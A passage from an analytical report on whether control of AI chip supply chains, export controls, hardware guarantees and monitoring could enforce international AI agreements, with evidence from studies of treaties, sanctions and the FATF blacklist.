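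| Reliable gatekeeper, better substitutes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 8 | No |
| Unreliable gatekeeper, poor substitutes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.4 | No |

With the other values in the top row unchanged, compliance fails once s exceeds 0.5 or q exceeds about 0.19. The properties of compute affect these quantities, since easier detection raises p and concentration keeps s low.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a dominant state that can demand no more than its target would lose by refusing. That loss depends on what the next-best supplier can offer, so power rises steeply as control approaches 100%. A state that controls 95% of an input is much stronger than one that controls 85%, because the target can buy only 5% of the supply elsewhere instead of 15%. They estimate that the coalition around the United States often supplies more than 80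 or 90% of the financial services on which a target country relies. South Korean and American firms together make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese supplier that won 15% of that market might matter more than any shift in share between SK Hynix and Samsung.

In practice nobody knows G. Frieden (2026) points out in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* that a government's actions reflect its strategy as well as its goals, so outsiders can't simply infer from them how much it wants something. L is also an average over people with very different amounts of power. If the army insists on an unreviewed training run, a cut-off that mainly hurts exporters and universities may not change the decision. Export controls also hurt the gatekeeper, because its companies lose profitable customers. The target will believe the threat only if it expects the gatekeeper's government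 to withstand those companies' complaints. Otherwise, its estimate of p will be low.

The model also leaves out time, which matters because a state that already owns its chips may feel the loss only after its training run is over. It also doesn't cover a state that can't get the chips at all, whose incentives hardly matter.

### The assurance problem

The state breaks the rule when the gatekeeper is unreliable, even though punishment is as likely and as heavy as with a reliable one. It may lose its chips even if it complies, so it has less reason to give anything up to keep them.

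A government that makes a threat must also convince the target that it will hold back if the target complies. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) calls this the assurance dilemma. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's later book, argues that steps that make a threat more credible and severe undermine that assurance. Suppose a new law makes cut-offs almost automatic and raises p, the chance of punishment if the target refuses, from 0.5 to 0.8. Its broad wording also raises q, the chance of punishment if the target complies, from 0 to 0.4. The pressure to comply is proportional to p minus q, so it falls from 16 to 12.8 even though the law looks tougher. *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's summary of the book's findings, reports that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, often because targets expect punishment whatever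 they do.

Iran had reason to expect that. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and reimposed sanctions, even though international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. SWIFT again disconnected major Iranian banks under American pressure, against the EU's wishes.

The extreme case is an export control that a government intends to keep no matter what the buyer does. Then p equals q, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and the buyer has no reason to accept a safety review, however much it needs the chips. Friendly states also have to worry about q, because the June 2026 order also hit allies that had broken no rule.

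Chavez proposes that the United States cut off trusted partners only on listed grounds, such as diverting technology or stealing model weights, and normally only after notice and a chance to fix the problem. Partners have little reason to rely on such a promise if the next president can cancel it. The power to cut off a partner rests on statutes that only Congress can repeal, while most of the restraints on that power rest on executive orders or policy. The promise of continued chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates, which American officials have called "ironclad", isn't law. The government made a firmer commitment with GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. An export-licensing office has no obvious way to give up its power so thoroughly.

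A gatekeeper might still want to limit its own demands. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, the dominant state uses its power to take all the gains from trade. Other countries foresee this, conclude that they would do just as well with a home-grown system, and stop using the dominant one. If the dominant state can commit in advance to demanding less, the others stay and both sides are better off. Complete separation follows from the simple version's assumptions, and the fuller model predicts only a tendency toward it. But the model adds a risk that q doesn't capture, because a state that complies today may face a larger demand later.

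States guard against dependence on foreign suppliers before anyone threatens them. *Incompatible Sovereignties* (Fu 2026), a master's thesis, points out that South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, yet the main buyers accepted no Korean rules in return for supply. In 2022 and 2023, the United States authorised about $52 billion for domestic chipmaking and research, and the EU mobilised more than €43 billion. Fu concludes that a supplier gains authority from others' dependence only if it can attach rules to that dependence. The case doesn't fully establish this, because South Korea never tried to attach any rules, and the subsidies were also a response to dependence on Taiwan.

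### The gatekeeper's exemption

A chokepoint works by withholding something from others, so it can't enforce a rule against the gatekeeper itself, even if everyone trusted the gatekeeper to keep supplying them. The United States can deny Nvidia's chips to a foreign laboratory that skips a safety review, but no foreign government can deny them to an American one. In the model, the gatekeeper's L is zero for anything it controls itself, so it breaks the rule whenever it gains by doing so.

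This also makes other states less likely to comply, because a state that stops training while its rival continues may fall behind. Suppose that G, the state's gain from continuing to train, is 10 if the rival holds back and 20 if it doesn't. A pressure of 16 is then enough in the first case but not in the second. A treaty can lower G by restraining both sides, but a gatekeeper's ban on others leaves G high unless the gatekeeper accepts the same limit.

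A gatekeeper can still police a deal between other states. In a companion article, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show that a dominant state can make agreements possible between parties that don't trust each other by threatening to punish whoever cheats. The United States could in principle use this threat to enforce an agreement between two of its chip customers to limit training runs, but not an agreement between itself and China.

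No state controls the whole AI chip supply chain. The United States depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers. According to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, China has about 90% of the refining capacity for rare earths, which chips and data centres need. China has already restricted exports of them. If each side can hurt the other, both have something to lose, and mutual restraint becomes possible without any authority above them.

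That would work only if the holders of rival chokepoints tied their threats to the AI rule. A government that withholds minerals in a dispute over tariffs isn't enforcing a safety standard. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, and would hesitate to cut it off over a training run. Rival gatekeepers can also make compliance impossible by imposing conflicting demands. Fu describes how American law required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to give up the app or stop operating it in the United States, while Chinese law forbade the sale of its recommendation algorithm without official approval. To avoid such conflicts, the rivals would have to agree on what counts as a violation, which would mean negotiating most of a treaty.

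The other reply is that law can bind a gatekeeper. Frieden sees the institutions that the United States built after the Second World War partly as such a restraint. He says they persuaded other countries to take part by reassuring them that the United States would not unduly exploit its position. He adds that the Trump administration appears to think the system does not serve American interests well enough. For AI, Just Security recommends formal agreements that guarantee access, modeled on the International Energy Agency. Since the 1973 oil crisis, the agency's members have had to hold emergency oil reserves and act together in shortages.

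A guarantee of access lowers q, but it doesn't put the gatekeeper's own laboratories under the rule. An American statute requiring safety reviews of those laboratories would partly reassure other countries, but Congress could repeal it, and no foreign government would have a right to object. To give them that right, the United States would have to accept a binding obligation, and the other parties would need something of their own to withhold if it broke that obligation.

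## Proposals that use computing hardware to enforce AI agreements

Under several proposals, states would agree on rules for AI and withhold chips or trade from any state that doesn't follow them. The proposals differ in how binding the rules would be and in whether anything would restrain the states that control the chips.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. In the version the paper sketches, developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and large developers would also need a company licence. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need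 a licence too, which they could lose for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer commercial secrets. Small states could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

Members would then restrict trade in both directions. If a country refused to regulate its data centres, members would sell it no AI chips and would refuse to import products that rely on its AI anywhere in their supply chain, such as accounting software built on a model trained there. Even members that make no chips could help by closing their markets. The import ban would be harder to police than the chip ban. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and a customs officer can't see which model a program relies on.

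Punishing a violator usually costs the punisher money, so each state has a reason to leave the job to others. To address this, the proposal makes the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, and therefore its AI trade with other members. This stricter version would be harder to launch, and it could unravel if an important market left. If the United States gave up its certificate, all other members would have to stop trading AI goods with it or risk losing their own certificates.

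This proposal comes closer than any other to replacing a treaty with a chokepoint. Trager and colleagues think the organisation would not need treaty powers, because each member would enforce its standards through its own trade law. Governments would still have to negotiate the standards and agree on who judges compliance, which is much of the work of making a treaty. They would avoid ratification, but without a binding obligation they would have no legal claim against a member that dropped the rules.

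Certification would also ease the assurance problem, since a country would know what it had to do to get chips. However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons.

The scheme also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. If the national laboratory in the earlier example worked for the army, its unreviewed training run would not break any of the organisation's standards.

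### A club of allies or a pact between rivals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement that would start with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips and on large amounts of cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining either effort. O'Keefe thinks the agreement depends on members' power to deny others these computing resources, much as the rules on atomic energy depend on control of highly enriched uranium.

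The shared benefits could include cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. They give countries a reason to join other than fear of losing chips, but a state might collect shared chips or model weights and then leave. Renting out access would probably be safer than handing over hardware, but the recipient would remain as dependent as before.

Each member would write the club's standards into national law, because O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services and diplomacy. A member that fell short of the standards would risk being expelled and losing access to AI hardware and software. The chokepoint would therefore help enforce an agreement, though a fairly soft one. The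 agreement would also help maintain the chokepoint, because American export controls depend on allied governments, which may want formal procedures that check the impulses of the strongest member.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with binding limits on AI training, led by two rivals, the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI. They propose the treaty because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

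| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10²² operations | Free |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, for instance for medical AI or self-driving cars, but the draft still bans what Trager's organisation would only license. Its main limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in the earlier example. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had already exceeded that limit when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

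To enforce the limits, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. Under favourable conditions, 16 of these chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would be too slow for a banned run.

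Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, which even members could buy only with the agreement of both the United States and China, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, which inspectors would monitor. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on renting to non-members, or on selling them API access, only as a possible addition. Allowing rentals makes sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous training, since a state that rents monitored chips has less need to acquire unmonitored ones.

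Controls on chips would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. These restrictions go much further than either of the other two proposals.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on state coercion where its chip controls fail. If a state, whether a member or not, appears to be working towards superintelligence, members may go from sanctions to sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres, although force should be a last resort. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters, but a determined government could ignore that duty. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left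 the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons, and that sanctions did not stop it.

### Who restrains the United States and China

A club of chip suppliers has little leverage over its biggest supplier. O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might instead regulate a favoured company leniently or build frontier systems itself. He also expects the club would be much weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry.

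The draft treaty includes China from the start, but either China or the United States could block a finding that it had broken the rules. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which makes such findings by consensus. The draft partly addresses this by letting any member act alone on credible evidence, with the Council reviewing the action later. Enforcement between the two main parties therefore depends on each one's fear of what the other might do, including restarting its own training.

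Scher and colleagues list some ways to give each side more leverage over the other, though they left them out of the draft. The two countries could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either one permanently disable the other's chips. They could make new chips that run only while several states keep renewing a licence. Or they could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Unlike a national export control, each of these measures would provide a way to cut off the country that controls the chip supply.

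### Rules built into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that would stay under agreed rules after a state has bought them. The manufacturer would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this second processor, which could record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key. By combining the records of thousands of chips, a state could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations without revealing anything else about the model.

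The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a run that passed a certain size without a valid licence, or stop the chip if the owner failed to install a software update every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. In the earlier example, a government that owned 30,000 such chips could not complete the forbidden run, even though nobody could take them away.

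Much depends on who sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues describe a range of options, from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. If the United States set the rules alone, every buyer abroad would be installing chips that a foreign government could switch off. If a group that included the buyers set them, its members would first have to agree on the rules and the voting, which would require something close to a treaty.

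The same device might also make supply more dependable. A developer could place a model on another state's chips so that the developer could not withdraw it and the other state could not copy or alter it. A later government could then not cancel access, as it could if access depended only on an "ironclad" promise.

Nobody has built such a device yet, according to Ansari (2026). Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms that a government or treaty body might use and rates each by how developed it was in April 2026, with different ratings for different versions of some mechanisms.

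| Rating | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections; cloud companies' billing records; rough monitoring of power use; recognising AI training from a cooperative operator's data; analysis of trade data; export controls; closing cloud accounts; reporting rules for large training runs |
| Near term | Know-your-customer checks by cloud companies; a registry of chips; software that checks a chip's location; limits on cluster size; full controls on the chip supply chain |
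| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; guarantee processors; off-switches in the chip; licences that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed; limits on communication built into chips |

Ansari considers that remote disablement needs engineering research and is politically speculative, because few states would accept another state's power to switch off their chips.

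The mechanisms that are ready mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory, while those that would let rival states check each other without revealing secrets are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the new chips another four years to spread. Meanwhile, the concentrated supply chain needed to impose such a design may erode by 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates and ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so they are best taken as rough guides.

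Physical inspection is an important exception because it suits a treaty and requires no new technology. Scher and colleagues therefore rely at first on inspectors with continuous access to the chips. This involves the sort of intrusion that led the United States to reject inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Software can help inspectors detect AI training. One set of classifiers recognised it from power, network and chip data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers have not systematically tested such tools against operators who disguise their work. Ansari argues that tamper-proofing need not be perfect, because a state laboratory might alter individual chips but could hardly alter thousands, and because tampering only has to leave evidence. A bigger worry is that someone could insert a backdoor at the factory, which would then be in every chip.

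### Finding chips that nobody declared

All these schemes depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which part of enforcement would fail first as dangerous training came to need less compute. They divide the task into three problems:

- Preventing escape: no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip that matters goes into a monitored facility.
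- Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors find every existing facility large enough to break the agreement.

They then compared eight proposals, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and an earlier proposal that Koopmanschap co-wrote. Four set limits on compute, while the other four deal mainly with verification. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips. Only the draft treaty restricts cloud access for non-members, and that restriction is optional. Two contain no measure for finding hidden facilities. So most of the proposals use the concentration of chipmaking to keep count of chips under an agreement, and far fewer use it to exclude outsiders.

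Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two problems to remain manageable even if the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor each known chip no matter how small a forbidden run becomes, though monitoring costs rise as more actors become able to break the rules. New chips come from a few factories, where inspectors can track them. Secret factories might become feasible, but they would be larger and easier to find than the computing sites they supplied.

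If monitoring fails, the fallback is to cut power to a facility or halt chip production. That threat is convincing against a company, whose government can carry it out, but less so against a government that has decided to break the agreement, because the shutdown would have to happen on its own territory.

Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it searched only for large sites and used public sources, so a determined search would find more. It had also traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owned them, although knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the location. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to unidentified owners in China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted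 for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, so the practical limit is surely much lower.

Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because these need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, since a 100-kilowatt load looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. They also employ fewer people who might disclose their existence.

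The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study, in which a computer program examining satellite images found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are little evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better than the program. But the figure is for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a state conceals its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think clusters near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

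How much this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, hidden clusters would need the following times:

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days |
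| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 290 days | 79 years |

Satellite monitoring suits a limit of 10²⁶ operations reasonably well, since a cluster small enough to escape detection would need most of a year or longer to reach it. It works poorly for a limit of 10²⁴, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed that in a month. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. To enforce their 16-chip threshold, they would rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, all of which require an honest government in the country.

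A higher limit is easier to enforce, but if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in about two years. Developers have also learned to spread training across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these were far smaller than frontier models.

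Controlling the supply of new chips makes the search for hidden ones more manageable. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden cluster that gets no replacements will wear out even if inspectors never find it. However, the chokepoint would have to take effect before the hidden stock grew large and cover every significant producer, including China's own chipmakers.

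### Feasibility and political will

Studies of this kind can show that a rule would be unenforceable, for example because the clusters it covers are too small to find, but not that states would enforce a rule if they could detect violations. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which might defeat an agreement before any technical limit does. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what would happen after someone detected a violation. Ansari does not examine which governments would support or oppose each mechanism.

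Some of the designs assume the political will to act. Trager and colleagues intend their organisation for a time when governments agree on minimum standards. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and suggest building it through joint declarations, emergency hotlines and exchanges of information. They cite many earlier treaties as models, but caution that these precedents show that such provisions are possible, not that they will work for AI.

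Under the draft treaty's timetable, much of the enforcement would still depend on political decisions. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin, and the same cluster would need about nine more months to reach 10²⁶. The other members would have that long to agree on sanctions, or on an air strike against a country that might have nuclear weapons.

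## Statistical studies of treaties, sanctions and blacklists

Most proposals for AI agreements assume that states will follow a rule if they would lose trade, money or chips by breaking it. Nobody has been able to test this statistically on an AI agreement, but researchers have studied dozens of treaties, hundreds of sanctions, and a blacklist that is supposed to work through banks.

### Which treaties have effects

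*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined the existing statistical studies of treaties across policy fields. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to pool their results. The analysis covers 53 treaties.

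The original studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A study with a large sample can have a high Z-statistic even if the treaty's effect was small.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. For example, child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, part of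 the apparent harm is due to which governments sign rather than to the treaties themselves.

A treaty on dangerous training runs would resemble a security treaty more than a trade treaty, so these results are discouraging. But Poirier and Hoffman also say that researchers have not studied some of the treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit. Security treaties are particularly hard to study because success often means that something didn't happen.

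The review also compared four mechanisms that treaties use to hold members to account: sharing information, monitoring members, hearing complaints, and enforcement through penalties such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement went with better results. This looks like good evidence for putting penalties into an AI treaty, until one counts the treaties that had any. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers:

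| Policy field | Treaties in the review | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding rests on only two environmental treaties. If those two did well for some other reason, such as cheap substitutes for a pollutant, the analysis would wrongly attribute their success to penalties. It also can't show whether penalties improve security treaties, since no security treaty in the sample had any. According to its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team had planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked out a chance result afterwards.

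Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. One possible reason is that a member can respond to a violation by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty prescribes no penalty. An AI rule might therefore be more effective in a trade agreement, but clauses on non-trade matters have a poor record. Nearly two-thirds of the preferential trade agreements in force have provisions on matters such as the environment, labour standards or civil rights, according to World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*. The study compared countries that had signed such provisions with countries that had signed similar agreements without them. It covered both enforceable and unenforceable provisions, and most of the outcomes they were meant to improve did not improve.

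In the treaty review, treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to have larger effects, which favours starting an AI agreement with a small group of countries or with the United States and China alone. Effects looked larger when researchers measured them at signing rather than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change governments' behaviour, although the same pattern would appear if governments behaved well while people were watching and then lost interest.

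### Whether high compliance means that treaties work

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states usually intend to comply with the treaties they sign. They argue that a government negotiates a treaty to suit its interests, and that its officials then follow the rules by routine because deciding each time whether to comply would take effort. They call this an assumption because they don't think anyone can measure compliance in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to express that record as a rate of compliance.

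Abram and Antonia Chayes think that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. In their view, states more often fail to comply because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack the money or skilled officials to carry it out, or the changes it requires take years. They think such problems call for clearer rules, technical help and patience. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes them as calling the effort to put deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time".

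In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states may comply because their treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. To judge a treaty, one therefore has to know its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

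Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth matters. Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating once, and cooperation is worth *c* to it in each period. If it cheats, the others stop cooperating for *T* periods. The state values each period at 95% of the one before. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

g ≤ c(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

With two periods of punishment, the sum in brackets is about 1.85, and it reaches only 19 even if the punishment lasts forever. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a longer punishment is needed to deter cheating. In Downs and colleagues' example, both sides start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but no punishment of this kind can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

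The history of arms control partly supports them. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the second left room for the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%, so both were easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more demanding, and its members cheated. It allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Ambiguous terms or a shortage of skilled officials are unlikely to explain these violations.

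Some agreements from around the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements without enforcement exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because their depth would be measured against the arms the Soviet system would have produced, and that system soon disappeared. They also picked their examples rather than measuring depth across a large sample. So they give a good reason not to infer much from high compliance, but they don't show how much enforcement a deep treaty needs.

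The Chayeses' explanation probably fits some members of an AI treaty. A small state with no chip inspectors may fail to find an illegal cluster, and training inspectors would help it more than sanctions would. But a government that deliberately starts a forbidden training run on 30,000 chips doesn't lack capacity. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the draft treaty against superintelligence is extremely deep, because it would stop companies from doing what they already plan to do. In their model, an AI violation could both raise *g*, because the violator keeps the finished AI system, and lower *c*, because it may then need the other members less.

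### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose main authors are Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its second edition (1990) covers 115 cases since 1914 and counts 40 as successes, a rate it gives as 34%. For sanctions imposed after 1973, the rate was only 24%. The third edition (2007) analysed 174 case studies and again found a success rate of about a third.

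*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. A "somewhat successful" result to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" therefore counts, because it scores 3 × 3 = 9. In the second edition, sanctions meant to destabilise a government succeeded 52% of the time, while those seeking major policy changes, other than ending a military adventure, succeeded 25% of the time. Giving up frontier AI would be a major policy change for any government that wanted it.

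In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five, about 4% of all 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the other side's demands, the concession followed the threat or the sanctions, and nothing else explained it better.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force or the threat of force settled the matter | 18 |
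| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| It was a trade dispute, not a case of sanctions | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Some of the original verdicts look wrong. The study credited sanctions with Hyderabad's submission to India in 1948, although the Indian army had conquered it in four days. It also counted a 1925 case in which the League of Nations rejected sanctions against Greece and made a naval threat instead. Other disagreements arise because Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether sanctions helped, while Pape asked whether they could work without force. In Rhodesia, which was under sanctions from 1965 until white rule ended in 1979, he gives the credit to guerrilla war. Sanctions may still have weakened the government, but that wouldn't satisfy his test.

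Elliott and Pape continued the dispute in a later exchange, which included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Baldwin, a political scientist, thinks scholars and policymakers disagree about sanctions partly because they are talking about different things. He would count sanctions as at least partly successful whenever they leave a violator worse off. Pape objects that sanctions could never fail by that standard.

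Neither the 34% nor the 4% success rate is a good estimate for controls on AI chips. Pape leaves out strategic embargoes, which deny a rival particular goods to slow its military progress, whatever the rival decides. Chip controls are strategic embargoes if a government means to keep them regardless of the buyer's conduct. The poor record of sanctions is therefore relevant only where the government offers to resume sales in return for compliance.

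### Threats that never become sanctions

Both counts concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed. If a target gives in to the threat alone, the government may never impose sanctions, and the case may never enter the data. This can make the counts misleading. Suppose a government threatens 100 states, of which 60 depend heavily on its trade and 40 hardly do.

| Targets | Number | Concede to the threat | Face sanctions | Concede after sanctions |
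|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly dependent | 60 | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Hardly dependent | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds 10 successes in 50 cases, or 20%. But the government got its way with 60 of the 100 states, including 50 that conceded before it imposed sanctions. Imposed sanctions look ineffective because most of the states that were easy to coerce had already conceded.

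Later datasets therefore also record threats. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Studies of such data have generally found that threats alone succeed more often than imposed sanctions. This fits the example, but many of these cases are trade disputes with modest demands, which Pape would leave out, so the finding doesn't mean that a government should threaten everyone.

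Governments also choose whom to threaten. If the government in the example had threatened only the 60 dependent states, it would have succeeded with 58 of them (97%), and nobody would have learned how the other 40 would respond. Most states have never tried to build a frontier model, so their compliance with AI rules would likewise not show whether the few that might try would comply.

The strongest deterrent leaves even less evidence, because a state that obeys a rule for fear of losing its chips does not appear in data on threats or sanctions. Its compliance looks the same as that of a state that never wanted to train a dangerous model.

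### A blacklist that works through banks

The closest statistical test of whether market access can replace a treaty comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing that are recommendations, not treaty obligations. Expert teams visit and review each country roughly every ten years, and the FATF publishes lists of those that fall seriously short. In extreme cases, such as Iran and North Korea, it calls on governments to restrict financial dealings with them. For most listed countries, it asks only for improvement and closer attention to risk.

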